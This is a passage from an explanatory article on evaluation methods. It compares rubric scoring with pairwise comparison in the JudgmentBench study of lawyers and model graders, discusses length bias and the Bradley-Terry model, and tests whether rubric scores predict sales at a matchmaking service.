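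To compare rubric scoring and pairwise comparison fairly, the researchers needed answers whose quality ranking did not depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions for each answer set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

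| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubric, the second row compares the scores of two answers and counts a tie as half. The rank correlation compares the intended order with the order obtained by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. By this measure, the rubrics' order correlated only very weakly with the intended one.

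Pooling explains how pairwise comparison reached 0.908 even though a single judgment was right only two-thirds of the time. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each independently chose the higher level 67% of the time, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling helps less with rubric scores. As Yang and colleagues point out, adding graders only brings the average closer to what the rubric rewards, which may not be the intended quality.

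The rubrics' individual criteria often failed to separate answers from different levels. About three-quarters of the comparisons between levels on the same criterion were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness, so these rubrics were unlikely to distinguish the three levels if all of them covered most of the same points.

Model graders showed the same pattern. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better by comparing pairs of answers than by scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher-level answer in 89.0% of direct comparisons but only 46.5% of comparisons based on rubric scores. With GPT-5.4, the average points earned rose from 9.4 at the lowest level to 10.3 at the highest, but the average deduction rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell slightly, from 7.5 to 7.3.

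### Objections to JudgmentBench

The biggest problem is length, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers returned to pairs they had already judged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, which was unchanged. The lawyers favored the excellent answer in 43.7% of their choices, down from 70.3%.

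Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model. Q is the advantage that comes from everything except length, and L is the advantage of being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. If both answers had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics in the full study, although the follow-up used only some of the pairs. The estimate of Q is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

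Still, a preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions. Lengthening the weaker answers may also have made them better. Among the original pairs, lawyers didn't choose the higher level noticeably more often when the difference in length was larger. The study can't show whether lawyers preferred length itself or the useful content that came with it.

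Another objection is that the six qualities always rose or fell together, while real work is often uneven. A memo can be thorough but have unclear reasoning, for example. Yang and colleagues later created answers that were stronger on some qualities than others, and GPT-5.4 again did better with pairwise comparison. It favored the better answer 58% of the time, compared with 45% when it used rubrics. They did not repeat this test with lawyers.

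Nagl also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the result may reflect these particular rubrics and not rubrics in general. He argues that real answers differ in which issues they address, which rubrics measure well. He reviews a study of four American law exams in which GPT-5's grades closely matched the professor's when it used the professor's rubric. Having GPT-5 compare pairs of answers with the same rubric did not improve the results.

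None of the six qualities is correctness, which may be the most important limitation for technical questions. In the instructions, "precision" meant engaging with the exact wording of documents, not making true statements. An "excellent" answer could misstate the law even when an "intermediate" one was entirely correct. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that lawyers can recognize depth and thoroughness without a rubric, but it doesn't show that pairwise comparison is better at finding false statements.

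### What pairwise comparison lacks

A pairwise comparison has no absolute standard. If we ask an engineer to choose between Answers A and C, one of them has to win, unless the engineer can reject both. Adding more comparisons does not fix this. Yang and colleagues combine the lawyers' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each quality level a strength θ and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = e^(θ_X) / (e^(θ_X) + e^(θ_Y))

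Adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the strengths only measure how the answers compare. No particular strength means "correct" or "good enough to use". If every answer improved by the same amount, the strengths would stay the same.

A preference also doesn't include a reason that graders can reuse. Once an engineer has written the filter rubric, other people can use it to grade new answers without consulting the engineer or the old answers. If graders know only that Answer B beat Answer A, they need new comparisons to grade a new answer. Nagl considers this a serious drawback for exams, where students need to know what they did wrong and their grades should not depend on who else took the exam.

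The two methods can be combined. An evaluator could compare each candidate answer with one that an expert considers just acceptable, and ask for a reason under each criterion. The just-acceptable answer would supply the missing standard. According to Nagl, nobody has yet tested this approach on legal answers. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide experts' comparisons rather than to produce the scores.

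### Do rubric scores predict results?

Most research compares rubric scores with expert opinion, but experts can be wrong about what matters in practice. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared rubric scores with sales at a matchmaking service, whose consultants sell subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored seven qualities in each of 60 conversations between human consultants and parents. The parents bought a subscription in 25 of them.

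| Quality | Spearman's correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Judging when to move forward or wait | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product and prices | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| **Weighted total** | **0.27** |

Only the first two qualities were clearly related to sales after the researchers corrected for testing seven at once. The total predicted sales less well than either of them, probably because it also included qualities that had little to do with sales. For example, if one quality has a correlation of 0.36 with sales and a second quality, unrelated to the first and equally variable, has none, their average has a correlation of 0.36 / √2, or about 0.25.

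Giving more weight to timing and none to memory raised the total's correlation from 0.29 to 0.35 (the 0.29 differs from the table because the researchers handled missing scores differently). They chose these weights after an earlier study of 14 conversations, so the improvement does not come purely from fitting the weights to the new data. But with only 60 conversations, the difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier study also shows how a small sample can mislead. Its conversations that led to a sale had lower average scores, mainly because it mixed human consultants with an AI that scored well but sold nothing.

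Sales are also a poor measure of correctness, because a consultant who made false promises might sell more. The weak correlation between accuracy and sales doesn't mean accuracy matters less to the customer. If a developer weighted a technical rubric's criteria by how well they predicted sales or user satisfaction, the rubric could reward persuasive errors.

*APeB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents adapt to individual users, compares rubric scores with task success. Models that succeeded more often also had higher average rubric scores. This agreement between model averages is encouraging but weak evidence that the rubric can identify which individual answers succeed, because a more capable model tends to do better on almost any measure.

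A better test would be easy to set up for the filter question. People could build filters by following answers with different rubric scores, and an engineer could measure whether each circuit works as intended. A similar test is much harder in law. Yang and colleagues decided not to judge legal briefs by court outcomes, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side.
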